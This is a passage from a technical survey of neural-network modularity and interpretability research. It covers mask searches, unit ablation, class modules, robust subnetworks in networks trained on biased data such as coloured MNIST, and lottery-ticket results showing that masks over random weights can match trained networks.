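| LSTM, pairs in turn | Pair 1 | 4 / 96 | 25 / 94 |
| LSTM, pairs in turn | Pair 2 | 99 / 3 | 76 / 42 |

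Neuropsychologists call this pattern a double dissociation, in which damage to one part impairs one function and spares another, and damage to a second part does the reverse. A single dissociation is weaker evidence, because the impaired function may just be more fragile. Both directions hold here, very clearly in the LSTMs. They mostly hold in the hidden layers too, so the separate input and output neurons don't fully explain the pattern, although the feedforward network's performance on the spared pair drops considerably.

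In a third variant, the researchers again deleted one pair's weights from the hidden layers, but this time left the input and output layers unmasked. Accuracy was around 90% on both pairs, including the one whose weights they had deleted. They could not explain this result, but suggest that the network contains several subnetworks that can each do the addition. If so, the control mask had cut off the spare subnetworks by removing their connections to the input and output. The same hidden weights can therefore look necessary or dispensable depending on what else the experimenter has removed. This problem may also affect the CIFAR-10 experiment, where every test used a masked output layer.

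The two adders perform the same operation on numbers from the same range, so the network could have learned one adder and used it twice, but it learned two. Separately wired modules therefore need not specialise in different kinds of work, and finding two sets of weights that hardly overlap does not show that a network has learned two different rules.

The reverse case is a network that either adds or multiplies two numbers, with the same input and output neurons for both operations and an extra input that selects the operation. The inverted masks separate the two operations badly. In the feedforward network, deleting the addition weights left accuracy at 13% on addition and 69% on multiplication. Deleting the multiplication weights left 20% on addition and 17% on multiplication. In the LSTM, either deletion destroyed performance on both operations. The network still specialises somewhat,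 since the two masks share fewer weights in the hidden layers than at the input and output. But in these experiments, sharing depends more on where the inputs and outputs are than on how similar the functions are.

Csordás and colleagues also found little reuse of weights in a sequence of digit tasks. Each task rearranged the pixels of MNIST images in a different fixed way. The researchers gave each task its own first layer, which was enough to undo the rearrangement, so the later layers could in principle have stayed the same. The network shared less than 20% of its weights between tasks while it had free weights left, and shared more only when they ran out. The proposed explanation is that reuse requires moving data from different places to the same module without changing its form, which is hard for a network to learn using only ordinary weights.

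By this logic, image classes should share many weights, because they all use the same input pixels. The class-exclusive weights in CIFAR-10 are therefore surprising, which is another reason to run the missing controls.

### Deleting one unit at a time

Researchers can avoid the biases of a mask search by deleting single neurons or filters, also called units, and checking every class. The results looked contradictory at first. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, asked whether units that respond mainly to one class are especially important. They defined a unit's class selectivity as

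$$\text{selectivity}=\frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average activity for the class that activates it most and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ its average over all other classes. A unit that is active for a single class scores 1, and a unit that is equally active for all classes scores 0. They then set each unit's output to zero and measured the effect on the test loss.

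Selectivity was a poor guide to a unit's importance. In a network trained on MNIST, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from deleting it was 0.095, and many highly selective units hardly mattered. In a CIFAR-10 network, the correlation was −0.428, mostly because of the early layers. Morcos and colleagues concluded that highly selective units may even be harmful, and that studying them to understand networks may be misleading.

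But the loss over all classes is the wrong measure for a unit that serves only one. Zhou, Sun and colleagues repeated the test in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) and measured each class separately. One of their networks sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place and has a unit that responds to beds. Deleting that unit lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23% on youth hostels and by 15% on bedrooms. A drop of 23 points in one of 365 equally large classes lowers the average by only 0.06 points, which is easy to miss. Deleting a unit that responds to waterfalls halved the network's performance on the waterfall class. In the last layer of filters, deleting any one of more than half of the units caused a drop above 10% in at least one class.

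With 365 classes, some class will show a large drop in accuracy by chance, so the worst-hit class's drop needs a baseline. To get one, Zhou and colleagues rotated the layer's activity at random and deleted one of the new directions instead of a real unit. The largest drop was smaller than with real units, which suggests that class information lines up with individual units to some extent. They also deleted units in groups, each time choosing the one that did most harm to a given class. Removing five units lowered accuracy on that class by about 28%, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40%, while removing the same number of random units had a negligible effect. The comparison with random units, which the CIFAR-10 experiment lacks, makes this a proper test of whether the class needs those units. But the grouped deletions tracked only the target class, so they don't show whether other classes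 need the units too.

The single-unit results also show that units often matter for more than one class, so "class-exclusive" is often the wrong description. The bed unit detects beds, and the network relies on beds to recognize several classes. The waterfall unit also matters for fountains and hot springs. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) likewise found units that matter for most classes, some that matter for specific classes, and some that matter for none.

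When one unit is deleted, other units may compensate for the loss. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) raises this objection to single-unit ablation and adds that ablation can show whether a trained network uses its selective units, but not whether it had to develop them. Penalising selectivity during training can test whether it was necessary. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) reports that Leavitt and Morcos ran such a test and found that networks do not need to learn class selectivity, and that in some cases it makes them worse. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) qualifies this by finding that selectivity is important in the early epochs.

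The two lines of work seem to disagree about dropout, but their findings can both be true. When Zhou and colleagues applied dropout to the last layer of filters, every unit in it became less important to any single class, and they describe the class information as scattered over all the units. Csordás and colleagues found that removing the class-exclusive weights did more damage to the network with dropout. Dropout penalises reliance on any one unit, so a network may spread the information it uses to recognise airplanes over many units. Deleting one unit would then do little, while a mask could delete the whole collection at once. None of these papers tests this explanation by comparing both kinds of deletion on the same network.

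### One module per class

If a classifier consisted of one module per class, a software developer could reuse one class's module in another program or replace a faulty module without retraining the rest. Pan and Rajan (2021), in *Decomposing Convolutional Neural Networks into Reusable and Replaceable Modules*, split trained image classifiers this way, building on their 2020 method for networks without convolutional filters.

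To build the airplane module, for example, they run the training images of airplanes through the network and remove every neuron whose value is zero or below for all of them. The remaining network classifies nearly every image as an airplane, because the parts that recognise other classes are gone. They therefore restore neurons that are active on a sample of images from the other classes, which together number the same as the airplane images. Finally, they merge the other classes' outputs into a single "not an airplane" output and delete neurons that contribute only to it.

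Recognising a class means telling it apart from others, so a module that contains only the parts of the network that airplanes activate cannot recognise airplanes. It must also include some weights that respond to birds and ships, so not all the weights needed for airplanes are exclusive to that class.

Pan and Rajan tested nine combinations of network and dataset. When they let the modules vote, top-1 accuracy was on average 1.77 points lower than that of the original networks. The modules were fairly large, with an average overlap (intersection over union) of 0.63 with the whole network. For a module that is simply a part of the network, this overlap equals the share of the network it keeps. Two random modules of that size would have an overlap of about 0.46 with each other.

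*Reusing Convolutional Neural Network Models through Modularization and Composition* (2023) replaces the activity rule with two search methods: CNNSplitter, which uses a genetic algorithm, and GradSplitter, which uses gradients. In *Modularizing while Training*, Qi, Sun and colleagues (2023) argue that any method applied after ordinary training will struggle, because ordinary training does nothing to keep the classes apart. Their method adds a small network to each layer that chooses which filters to use for each image. Two added loss terms make these choices similar for images of the same class and different for images of different classes. A class's module consists of the filters chosen for more than 90% of its training images.

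The table compares this method with CNNSplitter on the same four combinations of network and dataset, and adds results for two larger networks. The last column is an estimate for random modules of the same average size, calculated with the formula $q/(2-q)$ from the section on masks.

| Method | Accuracy, original → modular (%) | Filters kept per module (%) | Overlap of two modules | Overlap if random |
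|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNNSplitter, small networks | 92.66 → 89.77 | 56.76 | 0.578 | 0.40 |
| Qi and colleagues, small networks | 92.66 → 91.53 | 14.58 | 0.222 | 0.08 |
| Qi and colleagues, larger networks | 94.34 → 93.29 | 20.52 | 0.238 | 0.11 |

Training for modularity makes the modules much smaller with little loss of accuracy, but most of the fall in overlap comes from their smaller size. The small modules overlap almost three times as much as random ones would, while CNNSplitter's larger modules overlap only about one and a half times as much. In VGG16, the larger of the two CIFAR-10 networks that Qi and colleagues trained themselves, each module keeps 17.28% of the filters and the ten modules together cover 94.11%. The average filter in use therefore belongs to about 1.8 modules, so many filters serve more than one class even though the network was trained to separate its classes.

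For comparison, they measured which filters are active in ordinarily trained networks and found that every class uses most of them. This is consistent with the CIFAR-10 result of Csordás and colleagues, because a filter can be active for a class that does not need it, and two classes can share a filter while depending on different weights into or out of it. Each study of class modules tests sufficiency, showing that certain parts are enough to recognise a class, at least in combination with the other modules.

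### Modules that single neurons do not show

All these experiments delete weights, neurons or filters. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (Saha, Bergen and Khosla, October 2026) argues that these may be the wrong parts to look at. Two functions can use all the same neurons and still be separable, if each depends on a different combination of the neurons' activity.

The tiny network from the first section is an example. Neuron A computes 3 × colour + 1 × shape and neuron B computes 1 × colour + 2 × shape, so each neuron mixes the two features. But (2A − B)/5 equals the colour, and (3B − A)/5 equals the shape. An experimenter can compute these two quantities, set the colour to zero and convert back to values for A and B. The output is then 3 × shape, which no mask over the two neurons can achieve.

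Saha and colleagues look for such combinations with a matrix $Q$ that transforms a layer's activity into three blocks: one for each of two functions, and a residual block for everything else. They compare three levels of freedom. At the unit level, $Q$ may only sort the neurons into groups. At the orthogonal level it may rotate the activity, and at the linear level it may be any invertible matrix within a limit on how strongly it stretches some directions relative to others. The groups of directions it finds are called subspaces. To test them, the researchers set one block to zero at every time step, transform the activity back and let the network continue. They score the result with a double dissociation index:

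$$\text{DDI}=\max(0,\;s-c)$$

Deleting a task's own block lowers accuracy on that task (the intended loss) and on the other task (the collateral loss). Here $s$ is the smaller of the two intended losses and $c$ is the larger of the two collateral losses. The index is 1 for a perfect double dissociation and 0 if $c \ge s$. On the averages from Csordás and colleagues, the index for the two adders is 0.71 in the feedforward network and 0.97 in the LSTM that received both pairs together. For addition and multiplication, it is 0.03 in the feedforward network and 0 in the LSTM.

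The main test uses recurrent networks of 256 neurons, trained on 11 simple tasks from cognitive neuroscience, such as responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus or reporting which of two stimuli is stronger. In networks with the tanh activation function, which flattens out for large positive and negative inputs, most neurons take part in both of these tasks, and earlier researchers had concluded that these networks are not modular. Their unit-level index is 0.00. A learned regrouping of the neurons raises the index only to 0.08, but a rotation raises it to 0.37 and a general linear map to 0.47. Networks with the softplus activation function already score 0.59 at the unit level.

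An arbitrary 256 × 256 matrix has more than 65,000 adjustable numbers, so the method might create the modules it reports. Saha and colleagues tested this possibility. In ten networks trained to judge either the motion or the colour of a stimulus, the learned maps had an average index of 0.261, compared with 0.0009 for random maps with the same amount of stretching and 0.010 for maps trained on shuffled targets. The method also scored low, as it should, on pairs of tasks that share a core computation, where the best score under any linear setting was 0.052. These controls are much stronger than any in the class-exclusive experiments.

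The same networks show that a direction can predict a variable even when the network barely depends on it, although interpretability research often assumes that the network uses such a direction. A single direction predicted the motion signal well, with an R² of 0.77, but deleting it changed accuracy by less than half a point. Deleting the higher-dimensional motion subspace lowered accuracy on motion from 87% to 51%, and on colour only to 84%. The networks also used the residual block, since removing it lowered accuracy on both tasks to about 72%.

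The evidence on image networks is weaker because Saha and colleagues did not delete anything from them. They separated content (objects and their layout) from style (texture and colours), then checked whether an image's nearest neighbours in each subspace shared its content or its style. In Swin-Base, an image model built from attention layers, style matches were 16 times as common in the style subspace as in the content subspace under a linear map, but 1.1 times as common when the method could only regroup neurons. If a shortcut based on texture or colour is organised like this, a mask over neurons or filters cannot remove it cleanly. The ResNet family was the main exception, since even the linear map separated style from content poorly, with ratios between about 1.1 and 1.3.

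## Searches that use unbiased data: does a robust subnetwork exist?

A network that classifies digits by background colour may still contain weights that could classify them by shape. To test this, researchers freeze the biased network, train a mask on images whose colours are unrelated to the digits, and measure the unbiased accuracy of the subnetwork that remains. This tests whether the remaining weights are sufficient, whereas most of the class-exclusive experiments tested whether weights were necessary by deleting them and checking whether performance dropped.

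Unbiased images steer the search away from colour, but anyone with thousands of them could train a new network instead. *SFP* (2023), a later pruning paper, did this on coloured digits to get an upper bound for its own method, and the new network reached 94.0%. So these searches are mainly useful for finding out what a biased network contains.

### The digit module

Zhang, Ahuja and colleagues (2021), in *Can Subnetwork Structure be the Key to Out-of-Distribution Generalization?*, start with a linear classifier to show why deleting weights could help. Suppose 100 inputs carry the colour and one carries the shape. With a weight of 0.05 on each colour input and 3 on the shape input, colour contributes 5 to the score and shape contributes 3, so colour determines the prediction whenever the two disagree. Deleting half of the colour weights lowers colour's contribution to 2.5, and shape then determines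 the prediction. Their theorem for the linear case uses the same logic to show that, if the spurious feature takes up enough input dimensions, a classifier with suitably placed zeros does about as well as a full one on data like the training data, and better on data where that feature no longer correlates with the label.

FullColoredMNIST is a ten-class dataset built to test deep networks, in which the digit is the core feature and colour is the spurious one. *Exploring Optimal Substructure for Out-of-distribution Generalization via Feature-targeted Model Pruning* (2022) describes a dataset of the same name, where each digit has its own plain background colour in the biased images, such as red for a one, and a random background colour in the unbiased images.

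Zhang and colleagues studied networks from ordinary training and from three methods that use differences in correlations between groups or environments in the training data. GroupDRO minimises the loss on the worst group, and REx also guards against mixtures of groups more extreme than any in the training data. IRM looks for features whose relation to the label is the same in every environment.

Zhang and colleagues then trained a Gumbel-sigmoid mask over the frozen weights, using images with the same distribution as the test images. They call the resulting subnetwork a digit module, and conclude that even models that focus on the spurious feature contain unbiased subnetworks. The ordinarily trained network is the most interesting case, because nothing in its training discouraged the use of colour.

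However, "unbiased" is a strong word for this result, because a subnetwork can classify images correctly while colour still affects all its scores, as in the tiny network of the first section. The researchers also tested the mask on the same distribution that the search optimised it for.

### The functional lottery ticket hypothesis

Zhang and colleagues use these results to formulate the functional lottery ticket hypothesis: a full network contains a subnetwork that outperforms it on data from outside the training distribution. Frankle and Carbin's original hypothesis only requires a subnetwork to match the full network on data from the training distribution.

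Any improvement in unbiased accuracy is enough to confirm the functional version. A subnetwork with 75% unbiased accuracy inside a network with 74% would confirm it, though few people would call that subnetwork robust. The size of the gain is therefore more informative than whether such a subnetwork exists.

Finding a robust subnetwork is a separate problem from showing that one exists. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) describes the original lottery ticket hypothesis as well supported, but reports that researchers have no viable way to identify winning tickets before training. The functional version has a similar problem, because the search that demonstrates a digit module uses unbiased data, which people trying to remove a shortcut usually don't have. *Training Debiased Subnetworks with Contrastive Weight Pruning* (2022) is one of several attempts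 to find functional tickets using only highly biased data.

Zhang and colleagues made such an attempt themselves with a procedure called Modular Risk Minimization:

1. Train the full network.
2. Search it for a sparse module that should work outside the training distribution.
3. Reset the module to its starting weights and retrain it.

The standard version searches the biased training data, and *SFP* found its benefit unstable and sometimes negative on harder images. In the oracle version, the search in step 2 has extra information about the test distribution. An "oracle" method uses information unavailable in practice, so the result is best read as an estimate of what a perfect search could achieve.

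The oracle version tests something slightly different from the digit module. Step 3 discards the trained weights, so a good result shows that certain connections, with certain starting values, can learn the digits without relying on the colours. It does not show that the biased network already contained a working digit classifier. Nahon and colleagues make the same distinction. They read Zhang and colleagues as showing that one can in principle select a network at initialisation that will avoid the biased feature, which does not guarantee that a normally trained network contains one.

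Zhang and colleagues also tested how much the starting weights matter and whether the result depends on which colours are paired with which digits. They report that the learned structure stays the same for any pairing. A structure that only worked around one pairing should have changed when the pairing did, so this finding supports the view that the structure has to do with shape.

### Finding Fantastic Weights

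Nahon and colleagues' method, Finding Fantastic Weights, finds a subnetwork without changing the network's trained weights and doesn't retrain it afterwards. It rewards correct digits, as the digit-module search does, but also penalises colour information directly.

The method divides the network into an encoder, which turns an image into a list of numbers, and a head, which computes the class scores from that list. The researchers attach a second head of the same size and train it to predict the background colour from the encoder's output, without using its errors to update the encoder. If the second head can predict the colour, that information is also available to the first head.

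The search places a gate on every weight or every neuron of the encoder and adjusts the gates to minimise

$$J=\mathcal{L}(y,\hat y)+\gamma\,\mathcal{I}(b,\hat b)$$

The first term is the usual loss on the digits. In the second, $b$ is the true colour, $\hat b$ is the second head's answer, and $\mathcal{I}$ is the mutual information between them:

$$\mathcal{I}(b,\hat b)=\sum_{b,\hat b}p(b,\hat b)\,\log_2\frac{p(b,\hat b)}{p(b)\,p(\hat b)}$$

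Mutual information measures how much the head's answer reveals about the true colour. With ten equally common colours, it is log₂ 10 (3.32 bits) if the head is always right and zero if its answers are unrelated to the colour.

Nahon and colleagues reject the simpler approach of adjusting the gates to maximize the second head's errors, because it suppresses the correct output without removing the information. For example, suppose the head always names the next colour on a fixed list, answering "green" for red and "blue" for green. Its accuracy is zero, but anyone with the list could recover the colour from every answer, so the mutual information is still 3.32 bits.

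The search trains the second head and the gates while the temperature falls. It ends when the network performs the same with its soft gates as with a binary mask. This avoids the performance gap between the search and the final network that occurs in some other methods.

The coefficient $\gamma$ sets how heavily the search weights removing colour information against keeping accuracy on the digits. On Biased MNIST with 99% aligned images, a $\gamma$ of 2 gave 98.2% accuracy on digits and left the second head 21.5% accurate on colour. At 10, the value used in all later experiments, the figures were 97.8% and 15.7%. At 200, the second head's accuracy fell to 10.6%, close to chance, but accuracy on the digits fell to 23.3%. The subnetworks that classify digits well therefore still pass on a little colour information.

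Nahon and colleagues treat the second head's accuracy as an upper bound on the colour information that the first head can use. De Moura Matos and colleagues, describing their own version of the method, point out that this bound assumes a perfect second head. The search also tunes the gates against this particular head, so a low score may partly reflect that tuning rather than the removal of colour information. Training a fresh head on the finished subnetwork would measure the remaining colour information more fairly.

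### Results with one background colour

For each experiment on Biased MNIST, the researchers made a biased set of 60,000 images to train the vanilla model and an unbiased set of the same size. They used 60% of the unbiased set, or 36,000 images, to train the mask, and divided the rest equally between validation and testing. Each cell in the table gives the accuracy on the digit, then the second head's accuracy on the colour, both in per cent. Chance is 10% for each.

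| Aligned share of training images | Vanilla model | Mask over weights | Mask over neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 88.5 / 98.5 | 97.8 / 15.7 | 97.6 / 16.9 |
| 99.5% | 74.2 / 99.8 | 97.3 / 17.1 | 96.7 / 19.0 |
| 99.7% | 46.0 / 100.0 | 89.4 / 27.8 | 92.5 / 22.6 |
| 99.9% | 10.0 / 100.0 | 22.3 / 23.1 | 19.9 / 17.6 |

The gain at 99.5% is large. Only a tenth of the unbiased images are aligned, so the subnetwork's 97.3% accuracy means it classifies at least 97% of the conflicting images correctly. Its weights come from a network that misclassified a quarter of all the test images.

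The two kinds of mask do about equally well, with the mask over neurons slightly ahead at 99.7%. This is a little surprising, because a mask over neurons can't separate two features that share a neuron. In this small network, colour and shape seem separate enough for deleting whole filters to work.

Pruning alone does not have this effect. Nahon and colleagues also deleted the smallest weights of the vanilla model at 99% alignment, without a learned mask. Accuracy on the digits fell as sparsity rose, but the second head could still predict the colour easily. With 90% of the weights removed, its predictions were correct 98.3% of the time.

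MNIST contains only 70,000 digits, so a biased and an unbiased set of 60,000 each must share most of them. Many test images therefore show digits that the vanilla model was trained on, but with a different background. This overlap could inflate the subnetworks' measured accuracy somewhat, but the effect is probably small, since the vanilla model's 88.5% is close to the 89.1% that Bahng and colleagues reported for the same architecture.

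### Faces and damaged photographs

On CelebA, the mask over weights raised accuracy on blond hair from 80.4% to 87.1%. The second head's accuracy on gender fell from 72.2% to 50.0%, which is chance. Several methods that retrain the whole network do about as well or better, and the best reaches 91.4%.

The researchers also ran the search on recognising glasses, a task with no shortcut to remove. The second head was at chance on gender before the search, and accuracy at recognising glasses hardly changed, from 98.4% to 98.6%. The search still removed 46.6% of the weights, nearly as many as the 49.1% it removed for blond hair. Most of the deleted weights in these networks may therefore have nothing to do with gender, and the sparsity of a robust subnetwork does not measure how much of the network served the shortcut.

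The results on Corrupted CIFAR-10 also support this. With 99.5% of the training images aligned, the vanilla model was 20.5% accurate and the subnetworks were about 52% accurate. Across the levels of correlation, the search removed only about 2 to 7% of the weights, mainly in the first few layers. Removing them reduced the second head's accuracy on the type of damage from 89.7% to about 10%. Nahon and colleagues suggest that the damage is a simple filter over the image, which would explain why deleting a few weights in the early layers can remove it.

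However, the network was a ResNet-18 that had already been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, before the researchers trained it on Corrupted CIFAR-10. Useful object features may have survived from that earlier training. The pattern across correlation levels fits this explanation. When the aligned share drops from 99.5% to 95%, the vanilla model's accuracy rises from 20.5% to 43.0%, but that of the subnetworks from the neuron mask rises only from 52.0% to 61.0%. If the object features came mainly from the biased training, the subnetworks' accuracy would probably depend more on how many conflicting images that training included.

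The same caveat applies to the CelebA experiments, which used the same pretrained network, but not to the Biased MNIST results. The latter are therefore better evidence that ordinary training on biased data can itself produce a robust subnetwork.

### Two background colours

Multi-Color MNIST gives each image two background colours, one on the left and one on the right. The left colour matches the digit in 99% of the training images and the right colour in 95%. The search appears to fail here, since average accuracy falls from 58.9% to 36.4%. The table breaks down this average, and its last row gives the overall accuracy recalculated for a test set in which both colours are random, assuming ten colours on each side.

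| Left colour / right colour | Vanilla model (%) | Subnetwork (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned / aligned | 100.0 | 34.6 |
| Aligned / conflicting | 97.7 | 35.2 |
| Conflicting / aligned | 30.4 | 39.9 |
| Conflicting / conflicting | 7.7 | 35.9 |
| Average of the four groups | 58.9 | 36.4 |
| Both colours random | 18.7 | 36.1 |

The average weights each group equally, so half of it comes from images whose left colour indicates the answer. With random colours, only 10% of images would have a matching left colour, and 81% would have no matching colour. The single-colour experiments use random colours as their standard, and by that standard the search roughly doubles the network's accuracy. The apparent failure comes mostly from the equal weighting.

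De Moura Matos and colleagues compare the subnetwork's 36.4% with the 60.3% average of their own subnetwork, which they found without unbiased data. But theirs correctly classifies only 7.7% of the images with two conflicting colours, so it still depends heavily on colour.

The subnetwork of Nahon and colleagues does about equally well in all four groups, and they conclude that it no longer bases its answers on the background. It still misclassifies the digit in almost two images out of three. Perhaps the vanilla model never learned the shapes well enough. The penalty may also have been too strong, since the researchers chose a $\gamma$ of 10 on the single-colour images and kept it for this different dataset and network. Repeating the search with a weaker penalty could show which explanation is right.

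### Too few conflicting images

At 99.9% alignment, the search on Biased MNIST removes most of the colour information but leaves a subnetwork with only 22.3% accuracy. Nahon and colleagues attribute this to the scarcity of conflicting images, which kept the vanilla model from learning shape separately from colour.

Their formula for the information that colour and label share gives an idea of how little there was to gain from learning shape. Subtracting the shared information from the log₂ N bits needed to identify one of $N$ classes leaves the amount that shape can add once the colour is known:

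$$-\rho\log_2\rho-(1-\rho)\log_2\frac{1-\rho}{N-1}$$

Here $\rho$ is the aligned share. With ten classes, shape adds 0.112 bits per image when $\rho$ is 99%, 0.061 at 99.5%, 0.039 at 99.7% and 0.015 at 99.9%. The last figure is less than 0.5% of the 3.32 bits needed to identify a digit.

The conflicting images can still be enough for a network to learn shape. In Nahon and colleagues' comparison, BCon+BBal, which retrains the network with a loss designed to counter the bias, reaches 94.0% at the same 99.9% alignment. Ordinary training, however, does not seem to put the information about shape into the weights in a form that a mask can recover.

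The search used 36,000 unbiased images and could select from more than half a million weights, but it still found no usable digit classifier. The good results at lower correlations must therefore depend on what the vanilla model learned, not only on the search data.

A failed search at 99.9% does not rule out a robust subnetwork, because it may have missed the right mask among an enormous number of them. *Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2020) gives a theoretical reason for caution by showing that a sufficiently large network with random weights contains a subnetwork about as accurate as any given target network, without any training. The positive results need random-weight controls for the same reason.

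### Networks stopped early

Nahon and colleagues also varied what the network had learned by stopping the vanilla model's training at different points. They then ran the search on each unfinished network. In this experiment, 99% of the images were aligned, and an epoch consisted of 600 batches.

After ten batches, or 1,000 images, the network had already fitted the colours perfectly. Subnetworks found in networks stopped at any point in the first half of the first epoch had chance accuracy, about 10%. The subnetworks' average accuracy was 13.5% after one full epoch and 46.4% after ten, although the three ten-epoch runs varied widely, with a standard deviation of 18.7 points. Subnetworks from the fully trained network reached the 97.8% shown in the table above.

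After ten epochs, the full network classified only 16.7% of the unbiased images correctly, and the second head could predict the colour from it without error. Yet some of its weights, used alone, could already classify nearly half of the digits. If that gap holds up in more than three runs, deleting weights confirms what Izmailov and colleagues found by retraining a last layer, that a network can score poorly even when it has learned the core feature.

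These results also suggest that training a biased network for longer can help, at least when the data include some conflicting images. The network fits the easy cue first, and its remaining errors on the conflicting images then lead it to learn shape. If training stopped when training accuracy reached 99%, the network would still rely on the shortcut and would have learned little about shape that a mask could isolate.

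### When the spurious feature is never wrong

Without any conflicting images, the late phase of learning may never happen. By the formula above, shape adds zero bits once the colour is known. Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, studied this case with three datasets. In the first, each digit always has its own colour. In the second, each image joins a handwritten zero or one to a picture of a coat or a dress, and each digit always appears with the same garment. The third replaces the garments with cars and trucks. They then tested whether ordinary training had produced a network that could use the harder feature alone.

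Accuracy was at or near chance. It was 12.3% on digits with random colours, where chance is 10%, and 52.9% on the garments and 50.0% on the vehicles, where chance is 50%. Training had not required the networks to use more than the easiest feature.

Pagliardini and colleagues also tried Zhang and colleagues' 2021 method on data of this kind. The subnetworks it found did no better than random guessing, and Pagliardini and colleagues conclude that these networks contain no unbiased subnetwork. They note that earlier work often used datasets in which the spurious feature is not fully predictive, which may be why the claim that unbiased subnetworks exist had seemed so general.

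The harder feature could still be learned. Their own method trains a second network to fit the same labels while disagreeing with the first on unlabelled images in which the two features are no longer correlated. When those images came from the test distribution, the better of the two networks reached 90.2% on the digits, 94.8% on the garments and 73.3% on the vehicles. The second network has to use a different cue from the first, so this method pushes it to learn shape, which ordinary training does not.

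The failed mask search is weaker evidence against a shape subnetwork than the accuracy figures may suggest. On images where colour and shape always agree, a mask that keeps a colour classifier and a mask that keeps a shape classifier can have the same loss, so the search could miss an existing shape subnetwork. Testing whether one exists requires a search on images where colour and shape do not always agree.

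## Does the search find a subnetwork or build one?

A mask search on unbiased images can succeed for two reasons. Training may have left a working digit classifier among the weights, or the search may have built one by deleting weights until the rest classified digits. The second possibility is the main objection to any study that learns a mask, and it is serious because a mask can turn an untrained network into a good classifier.

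### Masks over random weights

*Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* (Zhou, Lan and colleagues, 2019) examines why winning tickets work. To find a winning ticket, researchers train a network, delete the weights that end up small, reset the others to their starting values and retrain. When the team froze the deleted weights at their starting values instead of at zero, the retrained networks usually did worse. Their explanation is that a weight that ends up small has often shrunk during training, so setting it to zero moves it in the direction training would have moved it.

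"Deconstructing Lottery Tickets" tested whether setting pruned weights to zero helps because training was already moving them toward zero. The experiment zeroed a pruned weight only if it had shrunk during training, and otherwise froze it at its starting value. These networks did as well as the original winning tickets at low sparsity and better at high sparsity. Zeroing the same number of pruned weights at random did significantly worse, and zeroing the ones that had grown did worse still. The paper concludes that masking is a form of training.

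If so, learning a mask should be enough to train a network without changing its weights. They froze a network's random starting weights, gave each weight a probability of being kept, and learned these probabilities by gradient descent. The table gives test accuracy in per cent. For the middle column of results, they also multiplied the remaining weights in each layer by the total number of weights divided by the number kept.

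| Network | Random weights, learned mask | Learned mask with rescaling | Trained weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, no filters | 95.3 | 97.8 | 97.7 |
| CIFAR-10, two layers of filters | 64.4 | 65.0 | 69.2 |
| CIFAR-10, four layers of filters | 65.4 | 71.7 | 75.4 |
| CIFAR-10, six layers of filters | 65.3 | 76.3 | 78.3 |

The mask results are slightly inflated because each is the best over all the sparsity levels tried, but the masks still perform nearly as well as ordinary training. They even overfitted in the two larger CIFAR-10 networks, as trained weights often do.

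The 97.8% on MNIST happens to equal the unbiased accuracy that Nahon and colleagues got at 99% alignment with their mask over weights. The experiments differ in architecture, and one used plain digits while the other used coloured backgrounds. Nahon and colleagues also don't rescale the remaining weights. But a mask over untrained weights can evidently reach this accuracy on digits, so high accuracy alone does not show whether the search found a digit classifier or built one.

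The effect also occurs with larger images. In *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019) gave each random weight a score, learned the scores with a straight-through estimator and kept the highest-scoring 30% of weights in each layer. On ImageNet, a subnetwork of a random Wide ResNet-50 reached 73.3% accuracy. A trained ResNet-34 has the same accuracy and about as many weights (21.8 million, compared with 20.6 million in the subnetwork). Training all 69 million weights of the Wide ResNet-50 gives 78.1%.

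Two results suggest that the subnetwork's accuracy comes from the number of subnetworks the search can choose from. On CIFAR-10, wider networks contained better subnetworks even when the number of weights kept was the same. The search also worked best when it kept 30 to 70% of the weights, the range with the most possible subnetworks.

Shen, Yao and colleagues (2021), in *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?*, obtained a similar result for translation. They took one random layer of a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, and reused its weights several times with a different mask each time. On two benchmarks, the network scored 29.45 and 17.29 BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. With pretrained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words, the scores rose to 34.14 and 25.24, or 98% and 92% of what trained transformers achieve.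 A few trained components can therefore help a masked network of otherwise random weights perform almost as well as a trained model, which shortcut studies that keep a trained output layer should take into account.

### Why random weights can be enough

*Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* explains how applying a mask can have the same effect as training. Suppose a target network has a weight of 0.5 on some input $x$. A random network has no such weight, but it has an extra layer with many neurons that $x$ can pass through. One of them has an incoming weight of 0.8 and an outgoing weight of 0.63. It contributes 0.8 × 0.63 = 0.504 times $x$ when $x$ is positive and outputs zero when $x$ is negative. Another neuron has weights of −0.7 and −0.72. It outputs zero when $x$ is positive and contributes 0.504 times $x$ when $x$ is negative. A mask that keeps only these two routes makes them act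 like a single weight of 0.504.

Such neurons are not especially rare. If the random weights are uniform between −1 and 1, about one neuron in 290 has two positive weights whose product is within 0.01 of 0.5, and equally many have two negative weights that meet the same condition. A thousand random neurons should contain three or four of each kind.

The proof repeats this construction for every weight of the target network. Each target layer takes two random layers, so the random network has to be twice as deep. Let $F$ be a target network with bounded weights and $\tilde G$ the masked random network. The theorem states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, some mask achieves

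$$\sup_{\|x\|\le 1}\bigl|\tilde G(x)-F(x)\bigr|\le\epsilon$$

The left side is the largest difference between the two outputs over all input vectors of length at most 1. The required width is polynomial in the size of the target, the number of inputs, $1/\epsilon$ and $\log(1/\delta)$. The number of weights the mask keeps is at most a constant multiple of the number in the target.

A wide enough random network therefore contains a subnetwork that classifies by shape, another that classifies by colour, and one for any other rule that a network of the target's size could implement. So the finding that a network "contains an unbiased subnetwork" is not very informative. But the theorem doesn't guarantee such subnetworks in the small networks used on coloured digits, because it applies only to random networks much wider than the target.

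The theorem also doesn't provide a way to find the mask. An efficient method that always found the best mask over weights would also solve the general problem of training a small network optimally, which is computationally hard under certain assumptions. A search can therefore fail even when the network contains a good subnetwork.

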